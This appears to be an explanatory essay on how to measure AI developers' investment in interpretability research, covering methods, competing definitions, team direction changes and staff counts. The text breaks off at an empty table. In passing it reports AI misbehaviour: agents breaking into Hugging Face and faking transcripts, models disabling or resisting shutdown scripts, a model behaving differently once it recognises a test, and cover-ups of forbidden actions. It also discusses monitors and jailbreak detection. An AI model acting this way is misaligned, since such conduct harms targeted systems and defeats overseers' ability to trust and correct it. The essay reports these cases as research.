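# Measuring how much AI developers invest in interpretability

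## What interpretability research is and what investing in it means

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. For example, a researcher might record the numbers passing through a chatbot's network while it replies, and work out what they represent. Asking the chatbot the same question a thousand times and tallying the replies would only test its behaviour. Specialist startups, non-profit groups, universities and the companies that build the largest models all do interpretability research.

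*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every frontier lab, meaning every company building the most advanced models, now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. Such a team could have five people or a hundred, and it could be growing or shrinking. Measuring whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers put more or less into interpretability between 2022 and 2026 requires defining what the work consists of and what counts as investment.

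### Why a trained network is opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so whatever a program does, somebody wrote the instructions for it. The developer of a language model instead picks the general design, the training text and the training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to growing a plant, where the grower controls the light, the water and the trellis but doesn't dictate the exact shape. The finished model consists of tables of unlabeled numbers.

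A researcher also cannot safely guess a network's method from its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

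The obvious place to start interpreting a network is the neuron, a unit that takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number. Researchers could sometimes interpret individual neurons in early image models. Amodei describes one that detected cars, partly based on whether wheel-detecting neurons were active in the area below. Most neurons in language models proved much harder to interpret because each responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

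Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that he and much of the field had misread the classic evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, came from an old image model whose design made its later layers overflow. He finds that ordinary design improvements since then, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He offers his argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers might learn as much for less money, because they could skip untangling neurons, which several of the field's main tools exist to do.

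### Features, dictionaries, transcoders and probes

A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept, such as a city, a surname in a citation or a bug in a computer program. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) compares neurons to letters and features to words, because a few features describe the model's state at a given moment far better than a long list of neuron activations does.

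To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, also known as a dictionary. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer of the model as compactly as possible, as the news site The Decoder summarises the technique. Call the layer's activity x, a long list of numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a list z, usually much longer, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z alone. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training searches for the settings that make this sum as small as possible:

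‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term on the left is the rebuilding error. The term on the right adds up the sizes of all the entries in z, which penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it switches on. The researcher sets the strength of this penalty with the number λ. Raising λ makes the copy easier to read but less accurate, because fewer features are active. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers used this method to extract millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers artificially increased this feature's activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

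A transcoder is a close relative. An autoencoder gives back what it receives, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into a layer and has to produce what that layer would send out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built transcoders for the MLP, the part of each layer that holds most of its neurons. In the formula, the target x gives way to MLP(x), the result of the layer's own calculation, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) sets out in applying the method to models of biological cells:

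‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The transcoder imitates a calculation, so a researcher can treat its features as steps in that calculation and work out how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness to the original and readability.

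To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects examples with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using the model's internal activity. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this for deceptive answers in open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models above 7 billion parameters, and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe detects correlation, so even when it scores well, the activity it detects may accompany deception without helping to produce it.

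Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of what researchers can learn by looking inside a model. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answers Austin. The answer alone doesn't show how Claude reached it, since the model might have memorised the question together with its answer. Inside the network, the researchers saw features for "Dallas is in Texas" become active first and then connect to a separate concept, that the capital of Texas is Austin. To check that the middle step mattered, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. Researchers call a chain of features like this a circuit.

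Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Because this kind of work takes so much labor, an outsider would first want to know how many skilled people are on the team.

Tracing circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network into parts a person can understand. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two other strands of interpretability. One builds models simple enough to understand from the start, and the other explains a single decision by finding which parts of the input influenced it. Some methods in the second strand only vary the input and observe the output, so they don't count as interpretability if the term means examining a model's internal workings. Sharkey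 and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently, which is enough to make two careful people get different totals when counting one company's interpretability papers.

### The claim that investment spread from Anthropic

Much of the interest in measuring this effort comes from the argument that one developer's investment can lead others to invest. Amodei made this argument in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said Anthropic put one of its earliest teams on interpretability, kept it there for three or four years without any commercial application, and shared the results. By his account, other companies then took up the subject, some because the work inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible than a competitor. He said hiring also contributed, because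 recruits often named interpretability as a reason for choosing Anthropic and he encouraged them to tell the employers they had turned down. Soon those employers had interpretability teams too. He calls the general strategy a "race to the top".

Amodei returned to the theme in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he said that Anthropic had published all of its interpretability work and had "often led the way" on safety generally. His April 2025 essay is the best-known call for more investment. In it, he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to "allocate more resources" and wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down", but he gave no figures in either case.

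Amodei runs Anthropic, the company his account credits, so the account needs outside support. Measurement can provide some by showing whether and when rivals' investment rose. It cannot show by itself why they spent more, but it can refute the claim that Anthropic caused a rival to increase its investment if that rival's effort stayed flat or grew before Anthropic had published anything.

Google and OpenAI, two of the companies said to have followed Anthropic into interpretability, had research on it before Anthropic existed. By Amodei's account, Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did most to establish mechanistic interpretability, worked on it first at Google and then at OpenAI. The group that became Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Anthropic may still have prompted other companies to expand or revive their interpretability teams, but nobody can judge that without some idea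 of how much they invested.

There is first-hand evidence that Anthropic's research has influenced what a rival's interpretability team works on. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team began his list of influential case studies with Anthropic research on whether a Claude model realises that it is being evaluated. This is better testimony than Amodei's because a rival's researcher has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But a team can change what it works on without adding staff.

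A company can also have reasons to want interpretability expertise that don't depend on what its rivals do. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The example doesn't fully separate OpenAI's interest from its rivals' actions, though, because Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers and helped build up the startup that OpenAI approached.

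### Inputs, outputs and use

A developer's investment in the strict sense is the people, computing power and money it puts into interpretability. The natural unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount of work spread over several people. Two researchers who each spend half their time on interpretability count as one FTE, although a staff page would list them both.

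Computing power matters because some interpretability tools take a lot of it to build. When Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had found millions of features in one of its models, it added that finding the full set was impractical, because the techniques of the day would have needed far more computing than training the model had. Two teams of the same size can therefore have very different costs.

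Money pays for staff and computing, and it can also pay for work by people the company does not employ. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. A headcount of OpenAI employees would not include Goodfire's staff.

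Outputs are what the work produces. Papers are the most familiar kind, but tools are outputs too. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software Anthropic released in May 2025 that lets anyone trace circuits in openly available models. Participants in a fellowship programme led that project with an outside group, Decode Research, so an output released under a company's name may not be the work of its permanent staff. Other outputs are too minor for a list of publications. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey present an improved technique for reading a model's intermediate concepts, with code, in *Circuits Updates* (October 2026). Anthropic's team publishes that series partly for findings it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about".

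Use means that interpretability informs a decision about whether to release a model, what to fix in it, or what to monitor after release. The main public evidence of use is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Use can take a great deal of labour without producing any papers. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put significant effort into investigating incidents in which Claude models behaved badly, because such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But a single probe that is cheap to train can run on every conversation a model has, which counts as heavy use even if hardly anyone works on it.

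Outsiders can see outputs and some of how they are used, but seldom inputs. An indicator is anything outsiders can count and use to infer the quantity they can't see. Indicators usually lag. People who join a team one year may publish their first large result the next, so a count of this year's papers partly reflects last year's staff.

### Level, share and growth

"More investment" can mean a higher level, a larger share or faster growth, and one can rise while another falls. The level is the absolute amount of effort, for example 30 FTEs. The share is that amount as a fraction of the developer's total research effort or staff. Growth is the change from one date to another, usually given as a percentage.

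The level of investment in interpretability can rise while its share of the company's resources falls. For example, if a hypothetical company's interpretability team grows from 20 people to 30 while its total staff grows from 800 to 3,000, the level rises by 50 per cent but the share falls from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Both a spokesman who announced the larger team and a critic who pointed to its smaller share of staff would be telling the truth.

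Whether to measure the level of investment or its share depends on the argument. Amodei's claim about the spread of interpretability is mainly about levels at rival companies, since a rival that followed Anthropic's example would have hired interpretability researchers regardless of its other hiring. A complaint that a company neglects understanding its models in favour of building them is about share.

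Shares also depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose the invented company employed 400 researchers among its 800 staff at the start and 600 among its 3,000 at the end. Interpretability then made up 5 per cent of research staff in both years, and its share of all staff fell because most of the new recruits were in sales and support. Growth rates mislead most when the starting point is small. A team that grows from two people to six has tripled but has added fewer people than a team that grows from 50 to 60.

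### From papers to people

Since papers are public and staff lists mostly are not, much of the evidence about investment comes from counting papers. Four factors make up such a count:

papers counted = people × papers per person × fraction published × fraction classed as interpretability

"People" means the FTEs working on interpretability during the year. "Papers per person" is how many papers each of them finishes, published or not. The "fraction published" is the share of those papers that the company releases, and the "fraction classed as interpretability" is the share of the released papers that the person counting recognises as interpretability. An outsider wants to know the number of people but observes only the total on the left.

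Here is the invented company again, with one finished paper per person per year:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 30 |
| Papers per person | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction published | 90% | 60% |
| Fraction classed as interpretability | 90% | 90% |
| Papers counted | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The team has grown by half and the published fraction has fallen by a third, so the two changes cancel exactly (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). An observer who sees 16.2 papers (an average) in both years, and assumes that the company still publishes 90 per cent of its work, concludes that the team still has 20 members when it has 30. A count reliably tracks effort only if the other three factors hold steady. If they change, the count may still track effort because the changes happen to offset one another, but an observer can't tell from the count alone whether they have.

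Each of them may well change. Papers per person can rise as AI systems take over part of the work, and Cammarata already recommends running interpretability experiments "at agentic scale", meaning with large numbers of AI agents. Papers per person can also fall if a team switches from writing many short papers to writing a few long ones.

The published fraction depends on what a company gains by publishing. If Anthropic did publish everything up to 2025, as Amodei said, its fraction could only stay the same or fall after that. In the essay where he called for more research, he also wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage". A company has a motive to withhold results that give it such an advantage, so growing commercial value could raise investment and lower publication at the same time, which is the pattern in the table.

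The fraction classed as interpretability changes when teams change direction. Smith and colleagues describe a change of direction at Google DeepMind during 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey reports one at Anthropic during 2026.

Even modest uncertainty about the three factors leaves a wide range of possible team sizes. Suppose an outsider counts 16.2 papers and knows only that each person finishes 0.5 to 1.5 papers a year, that the company publishes 60 to 90 per cent of them, and that 70 to 90 per cent of the published ones look like interpretability. Dividing the count by the product of the three highest values gives a team of about 13, and dividing it by the product of the three lowest gives about 77. These ranges are also invented, but none is extreme, and the largest possible team is still almost six times the smallest.

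Dividing the number of interpretability papers a company publishes by the total number of papers it publishes removes some of this uncertainty. If everyone in the company finishes papers at the same rate, and managers restrict publication equally across all subjects, those two factors cancel out. The ratio then equals interpretability researchers' share of the research staff, multiplied by the fraction of their papers classed as interpretability. It doesn't show the absolute size of the interpretability team, and a company that held back interpretability papers while releasing the rest would still look as if it had cut the team.

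## Which work counts as interpretability when teams change direction

Between 2024 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved towards work that only some definitions of interpretability include. A count of their papers or researchers can therefore rise under one definition and fall under another.

### Narrow, middle and wide definitions

The narrow definition covers only mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network. It includes circuit tracing and most work on sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The definition has to go by researchers' aims, because few projects would qualify by their results. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues wrote for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that sparse autoencoders make far too many errors to count as reverse-engineering.

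The middle definition covers any work that reads or alters a model's internal activity, whatever the purpose. Unlike the narrower definition, it includes probes and steering. In steering, a researcher adds or subtracts a pattern of internal activity to change how the model behaves.

The wide definition also includes what interpretability teams learn without looking inside a model. They might read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or change its instructions and see what it does.

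Interpretability is usually described as explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. This description falls between the narrow and middle definitions. It includes a probe that researchers build to understand deception, but arguably not one that only flags it.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer runs a probe on every conversation to flag users who want help with a cyberattack. The probe detects something without explaining it, so it meets the middle definition but not the narrow one. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes of this type, which detect models cheating at their tasks and are efficient enough to run in real time. Staff time is harder to classify than the probe. Designing the probe is research, but engineers may then maintain it for years, and a company could reasonably list them as security staff.

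Monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't meet the narrow or the middle definition, because written reasoning is output. Written reasoning can also be misleading, as in an example that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, gave in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Researchers asked a model whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number, then asked again with the two elements swapped. The model sometimes contradicted itself, and its written reasoning never mentioned the order of the words. Nanda still values this monitoring, because a model may be unable to do something difficult, such as sabotaging code, without writing down its plan.

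Under the wide definition, a tool that monitors a model's written reasoning counts if the interpretability team builds it but not if the security team does. A company could raise its total by moving people between teams, without anyone doing new work.

Some researchers train models to be easier to interpret, as OpenAI's team has with its sparse models. The narrow definition can include this work because it aims to understand mechanisms, even though it doesn't reverse-engineer an existing model. The purpose matters because models can also become easier to interpret by accident, as the image models Cammarata studied did. A developer that changed a model's design only to improve performance was not investing in interpretability.

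A forensic study of why a model misbehaved may or may not count as interpretability, depending on what the investigators examined. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91 pages. METR also had no way to query the main model involved. The absence of these words is weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI looked inside the model, but the published investigation relies on text, so it doesn't meet the middle definition. The text was also partly unreliable, since METR found that the agents had successfully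 faked parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. When Anthropic's interpretability team uses a model's internal activity to investigate an incident, its study does meet the definition.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that flags misuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | No | No | If an interpretability team does it |
| Model trained to be easier to interpret | Yes, if that is the purpose | Yes, if researchers examine its internals | Yes |
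| Forensic study of misbehaviour | If it traces the mechanism | If it uses internal activity | Yes, if an interpretability team does it |

The middle definition is the most dependable for tracking investment, because an outsider can usually tell from a paper whether the researchers used a model's internal activity. The narrow definition requires judging the researchers' aims, and the wide one requires knowing which team they belong to. A separate narrow count is still worth keeping, since it can fall while the middle count rises.

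### Google DeepMind's negative results

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activity from a small number of features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year, because a better score didn't show whether the technique was useful.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a practical test of how well sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in the prompts that users send to a chatbot. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse). They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not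 appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but just asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

The comparison involved three kinds of probe. As before, x is the layer's activity, z is the autoencoder's list of features and x̂ is the activity rebuilt from those features:

ordinary linear probe: score = w·x + b

sparse probe: score = v·z + b, where v has at most k entries that are not zero

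probe on the rebuilt activity: score = u·x̂ + b

Each probe multiplies the numbers in its list by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The researchers expected the sparse probe to do well on unfamiliar prompts because it would rely on only a few meaningful features, and so have less opportunity to learn accidental quirks of the training examples.

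The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A sparse probe with one feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The probe on the rebuilt activity also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing some information the task needed. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no single such concept.

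Sparse autoencoders did help the team clean its data by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing those differences may even have helped the rival method, ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple alternatives when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it is not fully independent support.

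One detection task on one moderately sized model could not settle the value of the whole technique, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues said they would not have changed direction because of it alone. They also cited disappointing results from other projects on steering models and making them forget information. They decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority "for the moment", keep the technique as one tool among several, and study other subjects, including models that reason in writing and models that researchers train to deceive. They speculated that the field had overinvested in sparse autoencoders.

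### The "pragmatic" programme

The team announced a broader change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on problems it thought mattered directly to making advanced AI safe.

Part of the team's reasoning was that models had become more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour that researchers had previously only predicted, such as noticing a test and acting differently because of it. The team was also disappointed by progress towards full understanding, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made substantial errors, with no sign that these would disappear. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate ("self-repair"), which hides what the disabled part was doing. Most existing methods also struggled with large models that reason at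 length and use tools.

Under the new approach, a project needs a long-term goal and a "proxy task", which is a test researchers can run today to see whether the work is moving towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but aim to check after about two weeks whether this has produced anything they can test.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference. This made the model less aware of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The team acknowledged that the subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misalignment,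 but doubted it. By its own account, the project used the model's internals mainly for control and was not interpretability, so it meets the middle definition but not the narrow one.

Another example does not meet even the middle definition. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Examining the internals of such a large model takes a lot of resources, so the researchers started with its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it complied every time, and they ended the project. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification, so the explanation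 may not apply to other developers' models.

The team described its change in scope as a move from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability". The first term meant using a model's internals only to understand it, while the second includes using internals for any purpose and seeking understanding by any method. The researchers wrote that the new programme as a whole was not mechanistic interpretability, and that they didn't much care what their team was called.

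### Whether Google DeepMind's investment fell

Neither announcement included a headcount or a budget, so it is unclear from the change of direction alone whether Google DeepMind was spending more or less. Effort under the narrow definition almost certainly fell, because the team said it had abandoned the goal that defines such work. It did not fall to zero, since Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of dictionaries, later the same month.

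Under the middle definition, effort may well have held steady, because probes and steering both use a model's internals. Spending on computing could still have dropped, since a linear probe costs far less to train than a dictionary. Under the wide definition, which includes nearly everything an interpretability team does, effort held steady unless the team shrank.

A made-up team shows how far apart the answers can be. It grows from 20 people to 30 while changing direction:

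| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People on reverse-engineering | 14 | 8 |
| People on probes, steering and other uses of internals | 4 | 13 |
| People on written reasoning and behaviour | 2 | 9 |
| Narrow total | 14 | 8 |
| Middle total | 18 | 21 |
| Wide total | 20 | 30 |

The narrow total falls by 43 per cent, the middle total rises by 17 per cent and the wide total rises by 50 per cent.

The date of the change is also uncertain. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile from a research training programme where he mentors, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious work to mid-2024. The lower priority for sparse autoencoders followed in March 2025, and the public announcement came in December 2025. Comparing narrow effort before and after the announcement would wrongly place much of the change in the "before" period.

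### Anthropic's new priorities

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers were still trying to lay foundations. Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that they were focused on superposition and hoped to extend their methods to large models later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described the old agenda as aiming to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. He reported that priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new ways of describing how models think at different levels of detail.

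One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may stop being enough to monitor them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developers need monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

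He also points to recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Developers need to find out what caused these incidents and explain it publicly. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. It now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

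Both companies moved towards immediate safety problems, but they drew different conclusions about models' written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team broadened its work partly because reading that reasoning had proved so effective, while Anthropic's team wants more work on internals partly because reading it may become less effective. The two views are compatible, since Lindsey was writing a year later about more capable models, and Nanda had told Wiblin in 2025 that this kind of monitoring was convenient but "very fragile".

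Under the narrow definition, Anthropic's effort probably fell as a share of the team's work, but Lindsey gives no staff numbers, so the number of people doing reverse-engineering may not have fallen if the team grew. Under the middle definition, his reasons suggest that effort held steady or rose, because the new monitors and many of the investigations depend on internals. His "basic science of model cognition" could fit the narrow definition or only the middle one, depending on whether a given project tries to identify mechanisms.

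The new style of work seems to have spread within the company. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praised Lindsey's five-person group for trying every available tool until it understood an odd behaviour. A year later, Lindsey was describing the priorities of the whole interpretability team. Anthropic also says the team increasingly applies its methods to real models. One such method is the natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe a model's internal activity in words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

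Research on the parts of networks continued through the year of the shift. The *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 included a study of which features are best for steering a model, and the June update introduced a new kind of sparse autoencoder. The June project and the improved reading technique that Ayonrinde and Lindsey published in October both came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. These few examples suggest that someone counting only permanent employees could miss some of the remaining work.

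### Researchers who still want full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the older goal that he presented as his personal opinion. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which reveals a little with each attempt and can give a wrong picture. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also argues that a safety measure nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change.

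Google DeepMind's team had complained that ambitious research lacked good tests of progress. Gao disagrees, arguing that researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still does the task. In 2022, one circuit for a simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models to be interpretable, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise.

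A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. They still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious agenda, since its results seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter defended the agenda by arguing that pragmatic methods have a built-in limit, because developers who train a model against a detector reward the model for hiding what the detector looks for.

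Other critics object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team had anticipated this objection and conceded in the announcement that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries. Its members disagreed about how much of it to do, but they thought the field already had too much because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. When asked, in effect, whether they were "just giving up", they said that, strictly speaking, they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

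They also denied that they had changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and said the company gave them a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check these claims, but their explanation is at least consistent with what Nanda told Wiblin months earlier, when he described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that a team can't pursue both understanding and test scores, because improving the scores becomes the main goal. His example of a method that fails at both is the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can trace which part of the internal activity led to a given description, and the system may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. If he is right, a middle count could rise for years while researchers learned little about how models work.

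Recent work on individual neurons may make the ambitious programme cheaper. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he examined have one main function, though he cautions that the figure depends on where he sets the thresholds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Using neurons also requires no additional training or labels.

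## Counting people

Staff numbers are the most direct evidence of investment under any definition of interpretability. People may also be the scarcest input. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. The team includes the company's main interpretability group. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) guessed that increasing his team's staff by a given percentage, up to about 25 per cent, would do roughly ten times as much good as increasing its computing power by the same percentage.

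Developers rarely disclose team sizes, so outsiders have to rely on statements by team members, staff pages, LinkedIn, author lists on papers, or job advertisements. Most of the figures they find cover AI safety as a whole.

### Statements by team members

Members of a team can count their colleagues, so a dated statement from one of them is usually the best evidence of the team's size. The main difficulty is knowing whom the speaker counted.

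In July 2023, OpenAI had just announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the team had "20-ish people" and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it was unlikely to pass 100 within the four years, because he expected AI systems to do most of the additional work.

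Besides interpretability, the team studied how people could supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check, and how models generalise from easy problems to difficult ones. Leike didn't say how many of the 20 people worked on each subject. He also explained that OpenAI had moved its work on aligning current products to other teams, where it probably involved more than a hundred people. Including them raises the number of people working on alignment at OpenAI from about 20 to probably well over 100, but neither figure is a count of interpretability researchers.

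*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published in August 2024, reports that the team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in 2024 up to that point. When a reader asked how big the team was, one of the authors replied that anything from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted as part of it. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products and on resistance to deliberate attacks.

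Together, these figures give a rough size for the start of 2023:

size at start of 2023 = size in August 2024 ÷ (1.39 × 1.37)

The two growth rates multiply to about 1.9, so a team of 30 to 50 in August 2024 would have had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The author calculated the rates using one arbitrary boundary but expected others to give similar results. The rates are fairly good evidence that Google DeepMind's long-term safety staff nearly doubled in under two years, but weaker evidence about interpretability, which was one of three "big bets" the team described in the same post. How staff were split may have been unclear even inside the company, because Shah wrote a few months later that team members generally chose their own projects.

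A 2025 recruitment post, *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability*, announced a new subteam within Neel Nanda's interpretability team that would put methods such as probes into Google's products. At first the subteam would consist of its leader, Arthur Conmy, and the new hire. The hire would spend about half their time on research and half on implementing existing methods, so they could reasonably be counted as one FTE or as half of one. The post also mentioned "other GDM Interpretability teams" that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, which a count of Nanda's team alone would miss.

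The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. Shah wrote in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was probably "substantially larger" than Google DeepMind's. He has no obvious motive to exaggerate the size of a competitor's team, but he was estimating from outside and meant safety in general. People also cite an estimate of about 50 for Anthropic's interpretability team, but it has no published source. Jack Lindsey's five-person group, which Smith and colleagues praised in December 2025, was only part of that team.

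| Developer | Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
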